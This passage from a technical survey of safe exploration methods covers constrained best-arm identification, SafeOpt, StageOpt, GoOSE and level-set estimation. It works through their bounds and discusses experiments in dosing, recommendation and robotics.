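They also applied the idea to classification, which suits the safe-answer requirement because a trial harms nobody. The learner pays for the labels of individual examples and must return an accurate classifier with a limited false discovery rate, the proportion of its positive predictions that are wrong. There are far too many possible classifiers to use BESIDE itself, so they simplified the method. In each round, the simplified version trains several classifiers on randomly perturbed labels, calculates both designs for these classifiers, and draws the next examples equally from the two.

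The Adult dataset has 48,842 examples, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The German Credit task is to predict whether a person's credit is good or bad. On both datasets, the method needed about half as many labels as random sampling to reach a given false discovery rate, averaged over 5 runs for Adult and 25 for German Credit. The comparison shows the benefit of choosing which examples to label, but the experiments didn't test either design alone, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from combining the two.

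### Testing benefit and harm separately

BESIDE measures reward and harm in every trial, whereas the learner in the drug-discovery problem of Cai and Kandasamy, published in November 2025, tests them separately. They prove that the average number of tests, with noise of variance 1, is at least

$$2\,\log\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}\,\sum_i H_i,$$

where $H_i$ is the cost of dealing with option $i$. To reject an unsafe option, the learner needs to show only that it breaks one limit, so the cost depends on the limit that it breaks by the most. If the option also performs worse than the best safe one, $H_i$ is the cost of the easier test. The best option has to pass every limit, and its $H_i$ is the sum of those costs plus the cost of separating it from the next-best safe option, if there is one.

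One of their experiments uses results from a trial of secukinumab, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. The limits are 0.5 for the probability of any adverse event and 0.25 for the probability of an infection or infestation. Applying the formula to their figures gives the last column:

| Treatment | Effective | Adverse event | Infection | Easiest way to settle it | Cost $H_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
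| 25 mg | 0.340 | 0.519 | 0.259 | less effective than 150 mg | 64 |
| 75 mg | 0.469 | 0.612 | 0.184 | too many adverse events | 80 |
| 150 mg | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0.209 | within both limits | 1,411 |
| 300 mg | 0.537 | 0.610 | 0.293 | too many adverse events | 83 |
| Placebo | 0.360 | 0.580 | 0.160 | less effective than 150 mg | 91 |

Distinguishing 75 mg from 150 mg by effectiveness would take on the order of 62,500 samples, because their effectiveness differs by only 0.004. Showing that 75 mg causes too many adverse events takes on the order of 80. For 25 mg, comparing effectiveness takes fewer samples than showing that the dose is unsafe, because it exceeds the limits only slightly.

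The terms add up to about 1,730, which means at least 4,900 tests at $\delta = 0.1$. More than 80% of this total comes from certifying the 150 mg dose. These tests are needed because of the constraint, not because of safe sampling, since the learner may test any treatment. Safe sampling would have been nearly impossible here because 150 mg is the only treatment within both limits. Even the placebo exceeds the limit for adverse events, so it could not serve as a safe seed.

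In each round, Cai and Kandasamy's algorithm tests the performance of the two most promising options. If it has not yet shown one of them to be safe, it also tests the limit that option seems most likely to break. As $\delta$ tends to zero, the number of tests matches the lower bound up to constants and logarithmic factors.

They compared it with methods that always check either safety or performance first, in simulations with five options and three constraints. On a problem with several types of inferior option, checking safety first took 4 times as many tests as their algorithm, and checking performance first took about 3.5 times as many. But when all the inferior options were unsafe and had higher rewards than the best safe one, checking safety first took 58% as many tests as their algorithm. A learner that already knows whether safety or performance is easier to check can therefore save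 many tests. On the secukinumab data, their algorithm needed the fewest tests.

Their lower bound also assumes that the learner knows which limit each unsafe option breaks. A real learner may have to test several limits before finding the broken one, and nobody has yet proved how many tests this requires.

### Returning a mixture under unknown constraints

Das and Basu (AISTATS 2026) consider a learner that returns a *policy*, the proportions in which to use the options. In one of their experiments, the options are 12 films, and the policy must give action films a weight of at most 0.3 and family and drama films at least 0.3. Small errors in the constraints can matter a great deal. In one example, shifting a constraint by 0.005 changes the best policy and raises the sample complexity to the order of 40,000. Das and Basu therefore accept any permitted policy whose reward is within $\varepsilon$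 of the best.

Carlsson and co-workers derived a lower bound for a learner that knows the constraints. Das and Basu adapt it by replacing the known set of permitted policies with all the policies that the data have not yet ruled out. By contrast, a learner that must sample safely has to exclude every option that might be unsafe. Das and Basu also subtract a penalty based on the estimated constraints, using Lagrange multipliers to weight each constraint. The learner recalculates this modified bound as data come in and uses it to allocate its trials.

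They give two algorithms of this type. They prove that, as $\delta$ tends to zero, the first, LATS, needs at most $1 + k$ times the benchmark number of trials for known constraints, where $k$ is the largest constraint slack at the best policy divided by the smallest. With slacks of 0.4 and 0.1, the factor is 5. But if the best policy lies on a limit, the smallest slack is zero and the bound is infinite. Such policies are common in linear problems, and Das and Basu's example has one.

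The theorem for the second algorithm, LAGEX, states that its number of trials matches the known-constraint benchmark as $\delta$ tends to zero. Taken literally, this would mean that learning the constraints adds nothing to the main term, which can't be true of every problem. Suppose the best option is barely permitted and every clearly permitted policy is much worse. To tell this case from one in which the best option is barely forbidden, the learner needs a number of trials proportional to $\log(1/\delta)$ divided by the square of the margin. The benchmark contains no such term, and the stopping rule for both algorithms uses only the evidence about rewards.

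The experiments fit this objection. LAGEX needed the fewest trials of the methods that had to learn the constraints. On a problem where the policies were hard to compare, it needed only slightly more trials than a method that knew the constraints, but on an easier problem it needed noticeably more. On the film data, LAGEX again did best, while LATS did no better than trying the films equally often. Das and Basu leave open the lower bound when the learner must measure both rewards and constraints, and how to extend the method to non-linear constraints.

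### When the number of trials is fixed

The methods so far stop once they have enough evidence. Bian and Tan (2025), in *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget*, study a learner that must answer after exactly $T$ trials. They use the same linear model as BESIDE, with one type of harm, and ask how quickly the probability of a wrong answer falls as $T$ grows. For large $T$ it behaves like $e^{-\Gamma T}$, with

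$$\Gamma = \max_\lambda\,\min_{(\theta',\mu')}\,\frac12\left(\frac{\|\theta'-\theta\|_A^2}{\sigma_r^2}+\frac{\|\mu'-\mu\|_A^2}{\sigma_c^2}\right).$$

The minimum is over all imaginary worlds in which the true best safe option is the wrong answer, either because it is unsafe or because another safe option is better. Half the expression in brackets is the average evidence per trial against such a world. The noise variances of reward and harm are $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma_c^2$. The best learner divides its trials to maximize the evidence against the world that is hardest to rule out.

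Their algorithm, BLFAIPS, approaches this division by treating the problem as a game. In every round, one part randomly draws a world that is plausible given the data but in which the current favourite would be wrong. The other part shifts trials towards the options that best distinguish that world from the current estimates. Bian and Tan prove that the error probability falls at the rate $\Gamma$ and that no algorithm can do better. BLFAIPS is the first method for the problem with the best possible exponent.

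If $\Gamma = 0.01$, the exponential is about 0.7% after 500 trials and 0.005% after 1,000. These figures ignore factors that change more slowly than an exponential, which can matter a lot when $T$ is small. The result therefore doesn't establish how reliable the answer is for a given budget. This is a drawback where safety matters, because the trials may run out before the learner has enough evidence that its answer is safe.

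When there is no agreed threshold for harm, the learner can look for the *Pareto set*, which contains every option that no other option beats on all measures at once. Bian and Tan treat this as a separate problem because the result is a range of trade-offs instead of a single best option.

### A limit on the total loss

*SHPRR* (Nouli, Sentenac and Schiffer, October 2026) studies a requirement that lies between safe sampling and a safe answer. A company wants to find the best of several new versions of a product, and it already has a trusted version with a known average reward $b$. A trial with reward $r$ causes a loss of $b - r$. The total loss must never exceed a budget $B$, and the number of trials is also capped. Individual trials can go badly, but the learner can't keep trying bad options. A trial that does better than the trusted version has a negative loss, which adds to the remaining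 budget.

This limit is much easier to meet than a requirement to sample safely. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a single trial can lose at most 1, and the learner is certain to stay within the budget if it runs another trial only when at least 1 remains. It needs neither a safe seed nor any assumption about how the options are related.

SHPRR builds on Sequential Halving, a standard method that tries all the remaining options equally often in each phase and then drops the worse half. Trials in the early phases lose more on average because many poor options remain. Nouli and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the average gap of the surviving options shrinks from phase to phase. SHPRR therefore gives more of the budget to the early phases, in proportion to the number of remaining options raised to a power between 0 and 1. With eight options and a budget of 70, a power of 1 gives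 the three phases 40, 20 and 10, while a power of 0 gives each about 23. Unspent budget carries over to the next phase.

In one simulated problem, SHPRR with a power of 0.9 found the best option in 93% of runs, compared with 53% for an earlier method that divides the budget equally. When one option was far better than the others, however, the older method AT-LUCB succeeded almost every time, while SHPRR succeeded in about 90% of runs. Another test used votes from the *New Yorker*'s cartoon caption contests, with 3,000 to 6,000 captions per contest. With a power of 0.5, SHPRR found the top caption in 53% of runs for one contest and 72% for another, more often than any competing method.

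The best power varied from problem to problem, and the learner can't know it beforehand. Nouli and colleagues suggest 0.5 as a default. They prove an upper bound on the error probability for a version that eliminates options using only the current phase's data, but the version in their experiments uses all the data so far. They have no matching lower bound, because the usual proof techniques do not apply directly when good trials can refill the budget. It is therefore still unknown how much loss a learner must accept to find the best option with a given reliability.

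## SafeOpt, StageOpt and GoOSE: enlarging a known safe region

BESIDE can try unsafe options because it only has to guarantee that its final answer is safe. When a bad trial causes damage and the only available assumption is that similar options give similar results, the learner has to start from options known to be safe and expand outwards. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, does this for problems with hundreds or thousands of options, such as the settings of a robot controller. StageOpt and GoOSE certify new options in the same way but differ in when they try to certify options and which ones they choose.

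In the original SafeOpt, a single function $f$ measures both performance and safety. A point $x$ is safe if $f(x) \ge h$, and the learner wants the safe point with the highest $f$. For example, a film recommender aims to find films the user loves without ever suggesting one the user dislikes. Later versions measure safety with one or more separate functions. The points form a finite set $D$, usually a grid.

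### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

After each trial, the learner recalculates the Gaussian-process band $\mu_n(x) \pm \beta_n\sigma_n(x)$ and intersects it with all earlier bands. The resulting band, with lower edge $l_n(x)$ and upper edge $u_n(x)$, never widens, so a certified point stays certified.

The learner then enlarges the safe region. It certifies a new point $x'$ if, for some certified point $x$ at distance $d(x,x')$,

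$$l_n(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h,$$

where the Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how fast $f$ can change. Suppose $h = 1$ and $L = 2$, and the band at $x$ runs from 1.4 to 2.0. In the worst case $f(x)$ is 1.4 and falls by 2 per unit of distance, so every point within 0.2 of $x$ is safe.

The upper edge shows how much the learner might gain from more trials at $x$. If $f(x)$ were 2.0, every point within 0.5 of $x$ would be safe. If any of those points is uncertified, $x$ is an *expander*, a point whose measurement might enlarge the region. Once further trials have narrowed the band to between 1.65 and 1.75, the lower edge gives a distance of 0.325 and the upper edge gives 0.375. If no uncertified grid point lies within 0.375 of $x$, then $x$ is no longer an expander.

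A certified point is a *potential maximizer* if the upper edge of its band is at least as high as the highest lower edge among certified points. The next trial is at the point with the widest band among the expanders and potential maximizers. This rule determines both when to enlarge the region and when to look for the best point inside it.

The rule is still in use. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) applies a version with several safety functions to a communications network, and *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) also picks the most uncertain point from the same two groups.

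### The reachable safe set

The learner can't measure $f$ exactly, so suppose it can learn $f$ at any certified point to within $\varepsilon$. Starting from a set $S$ of safe points, it can then certify

$$R_\varepsilon(S) = S \cup \{x \in D : f(x') - \varepsilon - L\,d(x',x) \ge h \ \text{for some } x' \in S\}.$$

Measuring the new points may let the learner certify more points. The *reachable safe set* $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$ is the set the learner ends up with if it starts from the seed set $S_0$ and repeats this step until no points are added. SafeOpt looks for the highest value of $f$ in this set, which may be lower than the highest value over all safe points.

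Dharmaputra, Reckinger and colleagues (2024), in *BOATS*, give an example while adapting SafeOpt to suppress pressure oscillations in gas turbines. A control setting $p$ ranges from 0 to 16, and the learner wants to make the function

$$100\,\big(3\sin(2(p+1)^{0.8}) - 0.4p + 7\big)$$

as small as possible. A separate constraint makes the settings from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15 safe, with an unsafe stretch between them. The function has its lowest value, about −155, near $p = 14$. From a seed in the left interval, SafeOpt finds the best setting there, near 7.5, where the value is about 101. It never finds the right interval.

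More trials would not help a learner that relies on the Lipschitz constant. Hübotter, Treven and colleagues (2024) give a short proof in *Transductive Active Learning*. If the learner certifies $x'$ from $x$, the same inequality certifies every point on the line between them, because those points are closer to $x$. None of them can be unsafe as long as $L$ and the confidence band are correct, so the learner cannot certify $x'$ from $x$ when an unsafe point lies between them. The safe learner therefore ends up with a worse answer than a learner that could try anything, which would need only a few trials to discover the right interval.

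The learner may not be able to reach all of a safe region, even if the region is connected. If $f$ dips to within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold, the learner can't certify the points in the dip. In one dimension, this keeps it from reaching the safe points on the other side, just as an unsafe gap would. In two or more dimensions, it may be able to go around the dip.

The proof doesn't apply to a learner that certifies points directly from the band, by checking that $l_n(x') \ge h$. Sui and colleagues mention this variant, which doesn't need $L$. Such a learner can cross a gap if the kernel makes measurements on one side informative about the other. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on a wave-shaped function with three safe humps, starting with known safe points on only two of them. With a kernel that reflected the wave pattern, their own band-based method found the third hump within 100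 trials, and SafeOpt did not. Dharmaputra and colleagues also certify from the band, but their kernel assumes only smoothness, and their learner stayed on the left.

*GoSafe* (2021) can reach separate safe regions when tuning a robot controller because it also uses information about the robot's state during a trial. It is guaranteed to find the overall best controller only if that controller keeps the robot within the states the learner can explore without risking failure.

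### The convergence theorem, term by term

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every trial is safe, and from trial $n^*$ onwards the certified point with the highest lower edge is within $\varepsilon$ of the best value in $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$. Here $n^*$ is the smallest number that satisfies

$$\frac{n^*}{\beta_{n^*}^2\,\gamma_{n^*}} \;\ge\; \frac{8}{\log(1+\sigma^{-2})}\cdot\frac{|\bar R_0(S_0)| + 1}{\varepsilon^2},$$

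with $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. (The paper writes $\beta$ for the square of the factor used here.)

The $1/\varepsilon^2$ is the usual price of accuracy, so halving $\varepsilon$ requires at least four times as many trials.

The *maximum information gain* $\gamma_n$ is the most information that $n$ measurements could give about the function, expressed as a reduction in entropy. Suppose the prior variance is 1 at every point and the noise variance is 0.01. If the function's values at 100 points are independent, measuring each point once yields $100 \times \tfrac12\log 101 \approx 231$ units of information. If the values are all the same, the same 100 measurements yield only $\tfrac12\log 10{,}001 \approx 4.6$, because most of them repeat what the learner already knows. A low $\gamma_n$ therefore means a few measurements are enough to learn most of the function.

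*Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) introduced bounds of this type for learning without a safety constraint. For the very smooth squared-exponential kernel in $d$ dimensions, $\gamma_n$ grows roughly like $(\log n)^{d+1}$. For the rougher Matérn kernels, with smoothness $\nu$, it grows roughly like $n^{d/(2\nu+d)}$. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) shows that this second rate is tight up to logarithmic factors. Because $\beta_n^2$ also contains $\gamma_n$, the bound involves roughly $\gamma_n^2$. With $\nu = 1.2$ in two dimensions, the values used to test StageOpt, $\gamma_n^2$ grows like $n^{0.91}$. The left side of the condition then grows only like $n^{0.09}$, until the limited number of grid points slows the growth of $\gamma_n$.

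The factor $|\bar R_0(S_0)|$, the number of points in the reachable set, appears because the proof bounds the number of trials between enlargements of the certified region and then counts the enlargements. While the region stays the same, the widest band among the candidates falls below $\varepsilon$ after a number of trials proportional to $\beta_n^2\gamma_n/\varepsilon^2$. By then, either the region has grown or it already contains everything in $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$. Each enlargement adds at least one point, so there can't be more enlargements than reachable points. This count is very pessimistic, because one measurement often certifies many points and the data from earlier enlargements remain useful. Doubling the resolution of a two-dimensional grid roughly quadruples the bound, even if the function is the same.

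### What the theorem implies about the cost of safety

The following trial counts assume 100 reachable points, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$, a noise variance of 0.01 and, for simplicity, $\gamma_n$ fixed at 10. SafeOpt's theorem requires about 20 trillion trials with the original choice of $\beta_n^2$, which contains the term $300\,\gamma_n\log^3(n/\delta)$. StageOpt's theorem has almost the same form but uses the narrower confidence band of Chowdhury and Gopalan. With a complexity bound of $B = 2$, it requires about 1.1 million trials.

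In this example, a much simpler method has a better guarantee. The learner could ignore the Gaussian process and measure each certified point 67 times, which is enough to know all 100 values to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. It could certify new points with the Lipschitz constant as before and finish after 6,700 trials. SafeOpt may well be faster in practice because it shares information between points, but its theorem doesn't prove that it is.

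The StageOpt paper also gives a bound for the search within a known safe region, which requires $32\,\beta_n^2\gamma_n/\varepsilon^2$ trials, or about 200,000 in the example. Dividing the bound for enlargement by this one gives

$$\frac{|\bar R_0(S_0)| + 1}{4\log(1+\sigma^{-2})},$$

or about 5.5. With 2,500 reachable points it would be about 135. Taken at face value, finding the safe region is far more expensive than finding the best point in it. But both figures are upper bounds, and most of the difference comes from the pessimistic count of enlargements, so they don't establish how much safety really costs.

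### SafeOpt's experiments

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with GP-UCB, an unconstrained method that tries the point with the highest upper confidence bound, and with Safe-UCB, which does the same but only among points certified as safe. They generated 100 random functions on a 50 by 50 grid and ran 100 trials from each of 100 safe seeds per function.

SafeOpt found better points on average than Safe-UCB, which sometimes got stuck because its selection rule doesn't favor low-value points at the edge of the region, even if there is a higher peak beyond it. GP-UCB found points that were better on average than the best reachable one, but some of its trials were unsafe. This is direct evidence that restricting the learner to the reachable set worsens the answer, even when the functions match the model perfectly.

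The second experiment used ratings from 943 users for 1,682 films. The team described each film by 20 numbers derived from other users' ratings, and set the safety threshold at the average rating. The learner could suggest only films that the user had rated, and received that rating as the result. For one user, the seed was *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had given the top rating of 5. SafeOpt then suggested *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user had rated above the threshold. GP-UCB's fourth suggestion, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below it.

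Over 300 trials per user, SafeOpt and Safe-UCB very rarely made unsafe suggestions, while GP-UCB made its first one much sooner. All three quickly found a film with the highest available rating. Many films tie for best because there are only five possible ratings, so this experiment is a much better test of safety than of the search for the best option.

The third experiment used data from rats with spinal cord injuries. Electrodes stimulated the spinal cord 351 times, using 126 different configurations. The response of the leg muscles had to stay above a threshold, because bad configurations can be painful and hinder recovery. GP-UCB again soon chose an unsafe configuration, while SafeOpt and Safe-UCB safely explored a large part of the reachable set.

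The 300 trials were enough to try every configuration more than twice, so the experiment can't show that SafeOpt needs few trials. The team also fitted the kernel to data from these stimulations, which a learner starting on a new animal would not have.

### StageOpt: enlarge first, optimize afterwards

SafeOpt compares band widths to choose between enlarging the safe region and optimizing. This is awkward if safety and performance have different units, such as temperature and gripping force. Changing from newtons to kilonewtons would make one band a thousand times narrower and change which point the learner tries next.

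Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, avoid the comparison by dividing the run into two stages. In the first, StageOpt always tries the most uncertain expander. It switches to GP-UCB within the certified region once the confidence bands of all expanders are narrower than $\varepsilon$ or a set number of trials has passed. The first stage needs only safety measurements, so doctors in a clinical trial could begin by asking patients only about comfort.

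The experiments compared StageOpt with SafeOpt on a grid of 25 by 25 points, using 30 random combinations of functions and 10 seeds for each. The safety functions had a tenth of the performance function's amplitude. StageOpt's first stage ended once the safe region had not grown for 10 trials, or after 80 of the 100 trials at the latest. StageOpt enlarged the region at least as fast as SafeOpt and then found the best point sooner, though the two performed similarly with a single safety function.

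The difference in the later trials comes from the search rule. SafeOpt keeps measuring the most uncertain potential maximizer, while GP-UCB also favors high predicted values. StageOpt's drawback is that it ignores performance throughout the first stage, so it may use many trials to enlarge the region in a direction where performance is poor.

Researchers also tested StageOpt clinically on one patient paralysed in all four limbs. Over 10 weeks, they ran 564 trials of spinal stimulation to improve the patient's grip, choosing among patterns on 32 electrodes. None of the patterns they tried was unsafe. After 300 to 400 trials, the physicians were confident that the learner had found the whole safe region, and after about 400, the stimulation clearly outperformed the best pattern the physicians had found.

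By these figures, more than half of the trials were used to find the safe region. The study did not compare StageOpt with another method, so it is unknown how many of those trials were necessary. The improvement is also hard to attribute to StageOpt alone. The method assumes that the patient's response to a given pattern stays the same, but 10 weeks of therapy could have improved the patient's grip with any pattern.

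### GoOSE: enlarge only where another algorithm wants to go

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, give an example in which StageOpt keeps measuring points near the safety limit even though the best point is already certified. Their method, GoOSE, is an add-on for an existing algorithm that ignores safety, such as GP-UCB. They call this algorithm the oracle.

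GoOSE keeps two regions. The certified region contains the points that are safe even if $f$ is as low as the band allows. The optimistic region contains the points that the learner might still be able to certify if $f$ is as high as the band allows, minus $\varepsilon$ to account for the limits of measurement. The oracle proposes a point in the optimistic region, and the learner tries it if it is already certified.

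If the oracle's proposal is not yet certified safe, GoOSE ranks the uncertified points by how useful they are for reaching it, for example by their distance from it. It then picks the highest-ranked point that a measurement inside the certified region might certify, and measures the most uncertain point in that region that could certify it. It repeats this until it has either certified the proposal or removed it from the optimistic region, and then returns to the oracle. It does not measure points whose safety value is already known to within $\varepsilon$.

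Turchetta and colleagues prove that GoOSE takes at most about $n^*$ of these extra measurements, the same bound as for SafeOpt. After that, the oracle makes the proposals it would have made if it had known a fixed safe set from the start. Safety therefore adds measurements to the oracle's own trials, and GoOSE takes the maximum number only if the oracle's proposals require it.

In tests where the same function measured safety and performance, GoOSE with GP-UCB converged faster than SafeOpt and StageOpt. The advantage was larger in two dimensions than in one, because a two-dimensional region has many more edge points that don't lead to better ones. These tests suit GoOSE because the points near the safety limit are the worst-performing safe points, so trying them helps only if something better lies beyond.

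In a simulation, a Mars rover had to find a route to a target over real terrain without crossing slopes steeper than 25 degrees. Across 64 scenarios, GoOSE needed on average 30% as many samples to find a first safe route as the team's earlier method, which explores the safe region in every direction. On 800 artificial maps, GoOSE needed 2.5 times fewer samples.

Unlike the rover, an optimizer has no fixed target, so its next point is a guess. Hübotter and colleagues found that GoOSE does not always need fewer trials than SafeOpt. GP-UCB favors uncertain points, so it may propose a distant one only because nothing is known about it. GoOSE then tries to enlarge the region in that direction, even if the proposal is poor, and may continue until it has measured every certified point to within $\varepsilon$.

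In the SafeBAI-Linear experiment, for example, drugs 3 to 5 are inferior only because their safe doses are low. If the learner assumes only smoothness, an oracle that looks for large effects will keep proposing high doses of these drugs. To reject these proposals, GoOSE has to measure harm close to the safe dose limits of all three. StageOpt would map these limits before comparing the drugs, and SafeOpt would map them while comparing the drugs.

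Hübotter and colleagues replace the two groups in SafeOpt with a single set of targets, the points that might be safe and might also be better than the best certified point. The learner tries the certified point that most reduces its uncertainty about these targets, so it does not aim to enlarge the region towards points already known to be inferior. The method matched or outperformed SafeOpt in two artificial problems and in a simulation of tuning a quadcopter that had to stay at least half a metre above the ground. Hübotter and colleagues also prove that the method eventually comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best reachable value.

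### Does SafeOpt know when to stop?

Wang and colleagues designed SafeBAI-Linear with SafeOpt in mind. They call SafeOpt "unverifiable" because, in their view, it has no stopping condition that guarantees the learner has found the best value. They also argue that it may explore inferior arms too much and that it has neither a tight upper bound nor a lower bound on the number of trials.

SafeOpt can stop when no expander or potential maximizer has a band wider than $\varepsilon$. Sui and colleagues state that, with high probability, its answer is then within $\varepsilon$ of the best value in $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$. The learner can check this condition after every trial because it knows the widths, and it can reduce $\varepsilon$ during the run because the band is valid for all trials at once.

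This still falls short of identifying the best arm. Suppose the learner applies the rule to the proportional dosing model, with harm as the safety function and a fine grid of doses. The reachable doses of a drug end where the harm is $\varepsilon$ below the threshold, and the effect there is $\varepsilon\theta/\mu$ lower than at the true limit. The answer may fall short of the best reachable value by another $\varepsilon$, so the total shortfall is at most

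$$\Big(1 + \frac{\theta_*}{\mu_*}\Big)\varepsilon,$$

where the star again marks the best drug. If this is less than the smallest gap, the learner has found the best drug. For the five drugs, any $\varepsilon$ below 0.2 would do. But the learner knows neither the gap nor $\theta_*/\mu_*$ beforehand, and if it assumes only smoothness, it can't rule out that a drug improves sharply in the last stretch before its limit. SafeOpt can therefore certify a nearly best reachable dose, while certifying the best drug requires further assumptions.

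The criticism that SafeOpt explores too much is well founded. When safety and performance are separate functions, its definition of an expander ignores performance, so the stopping condition requires accurate measurements near the limit of every drug, including clearly inferior ones. Some of this effort is unavoidable if the learner assumes only smoothness, because an inferior drug might become effective at a higher dose. But in the proportional experiment, Wang and colleagues gave SafeOpt a linear kernel, which let it use much the same structure as SafeBAI-Linear, and it was still slower. The stopping rule they added may account for part of the difference.

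The repeated-measurement method shows that SafeOpt's upper bound is far from tight. Without a lower bound, it is unclear how many of SafeOpt's trials any safe learner would need.

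## Level-set estimation: mapping a safety boundary from one side

SafeOpt maps the safe region only to find the best point. Sometimes the map itself is the goal, as when a doctor wants to know the highest tolerable dose at every age. In *level-set estimation*, the learner must sort a finite set $D$ of points into those with $f(x) > h$ and those with $f(x) \le h$, where $h$ is a known threshold. Because trials can't conclusively classify a point exactly at the threshold, the learner aims for an ε-accurate map, in which $f(x)$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $h$ at every misclassified point.

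Most level-set estimation methods let the learner measure any point, on either side of the boundary. Their results show how many measurements it takes to map the boundary without a safety requirement.

### Measuring the most doubtful point

Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, use a Gaussian-process band with lower edge $l_n(x)$ and upper edge $u_n(x)$, which never widens. The learner labels a point as above the threshold once $l_n(x) > h - \varepsilon$, and as below it once $u_n(x) \le h + \varepsilon$. It then measures the unlabelled point with the greatest *ambiguity*,

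$$\min\{u_n(x) - h,\; h - l_n(x)\}.$$

Suppose the threshold is $h = 1$. A point with a band from 0.4 to 1.8 has an ambiguity of 0.6. A band from 0.9 to 3 is wider, but its ambiguity is only 0.1 because it extends just 0.1 below the threshold.

The analysis assumes that $f$ is a random draw from a known Gaussian process. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm, called LSE, returns an ε-accurate map. It stops after at most $n^*$ trials, the smallest number that satisfies

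$$\frac{n^*}{\beta_{n^*}^2\,\gamma_{n^*}} \;\ge\; \frac{2}{\log(1+\sigma^{-2})}\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \beta_n^2 = 2\log\frac{|D|\,\pi^2n^2}{6\delta}.$$

For 100 points and the values in the SafeOpt example ($\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$, a noise variance of 0.01 and $\gamma_n$ fixed at 10), the theorem requires about 24,500 trials. Measuring every point 17 times would give the same guarantee with 1,700. The theorem becomes useful on finer grids, because the number of trials it requires grows only logarithmically with the number of points. With 10,000 points and the same $\gamma_n$, it requires about 29,000 trials, while measuring every point often enough for the same guarantee would take 260,000.

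SafeOpt's condition has the same form, but its right-hand side is larger by a factor of $4(|\bar R_0(S_0)|+1)$, which is 404 for 100 reachable points. LSE can measure any unlabelled point from the start, so the greatest ambiguity never rises. A safe learner keeps gaining access to new points whose confidence bands are wide, and SafeOpt's proof restarts its count of measurements each time.

Gotovos and colleagues tested LSE on chlorophyll levels in Lake Zurich and on the response times of 1,568 internet servers. It performed about as well as the older "straddle" rule, which scores points in nearly the same way. Both clearly beat a rule that always measures the most uncertain point, because that rule spends trials on points far from the threshold. In these tests the team fixed the width of the band at 3 standard deviations because the value in the theorem is fairly conservative.

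The method works on a finite grid. *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) gives a similar result for continuous domains, where the only points left unclassified after enough trials lie close to the threshold.

None of this carries over directly to safe sampling. LSE measures only unlabelled points, where the lower edge of the band is below the threshold, and a safe learner may not try such points.

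### Counting easy points as easy

The LSE bound depends on the accuracy $\varepsilon$ but not on how far the points actually lie from the threshold. Mason, Camilleri and colleagues (2021), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Level Set Estimation*, give bounds that do. If $f$ is linear in known features and the noise has variance 1, any algorithm that returns the exact map with probability at least $1-\delta$ needs on average at least

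$$2\log\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}\;\min_\lambda\,\max_{x}\,\frac{\|x\|^2_{A^{-1}}}{(f(x)-h)^2}$$

trials. As in BESIDE, whose safety design has much the same form, $\lambda$ gives each point's share of the trials and $A = \sum_x\lambda_x xx^\top$.

For points that share no parameters, the minimum is the sum of $1/(f(x)-h)^2$. For 100 such points at distances 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1 from the threshold, the sum is about 16,350, of which the closest point contributes 10,000. Earlier bounds treated every point as if it were as hard as the hardest, which would give a million here.

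The ideal division of trials depends on the unknown function, so the algorithm, MELK, approaches it in rounds. In each round, MELK halves its error tolerance, removes the points it can already classify, and calculates the best division of trials among the rest. The number of trials MELK needs matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the noise and the range of $f$. In a demonstration on a 30 by 30 grid, the first round spread the trials almost evenly, and the last rounds used only the points nearest the boundary.

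MELK can return either every point not shown to be below the threshold or only the points shown to be above it. The second is the sensible choice for a safety map because it leaves out uncertain points.

Restricting $\lambda$ to safe points raises the bound for a safe learner by an amount that depends on the structure. If the points share no parameters, the bound is infinite, as with the three independent options used to illustrate BESIDE. If $f$ is a straight line, the increase can be small. Suppose $f$ falls linearly from 0.5 above the threshold at $x = 0$ to 0.5 below it at $x = 1$, and the hardest points to classify are at 0.49 and 0.51. A learner confined to $x \le 0.49$ needs only 17% more trials to estimate $f(0.51)$ than one that can sample both ends of the line, excluding the trials it needs to find out how far along the line it can safely sample.

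### Forbidding samples below the threshold

Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018), in *Robust Super-Level Set Estimation using Gaussian Processes*, noted that the level-set methods they knew of all let the learner measure anywhere. Their method, RMILE, needs little change to work from one side. It measures the point expected to add most to the region already classified as above the threshold, so it tends to expand that region outwards. A small bonus for uncertainty keeps it from getting stuck.

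In the safe variant, which they describe in an appendix, the learner may measure a point only if

$$\mu_n(x) - 1.96\sqrt{\sigma_n(x)^2 + \sigma^2} > h.$$

The noise variance $\sigma^2$ appears here because both the true value and the measured value should stay above the threshold. The learner also needs either a safe seed or a prior under which at least one point already passes the test.

One test of this method used the heights of Maunga Whau, a volcano in Auckland, on a grid of 87 by 61 points with a threshold of 150 metres. In each of 10 runs, the learner started from a seed above the threshold and took 40 samples. None were below 150 metres, but the learner rarely sampled near the boundary and mostly went no lower than about 160 metres. The measurement noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 metres, was too small to explain this margin. The learner was still uncertain about the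 ground it had not visited, since it sampled fewer than 1% of the grid points in each run.

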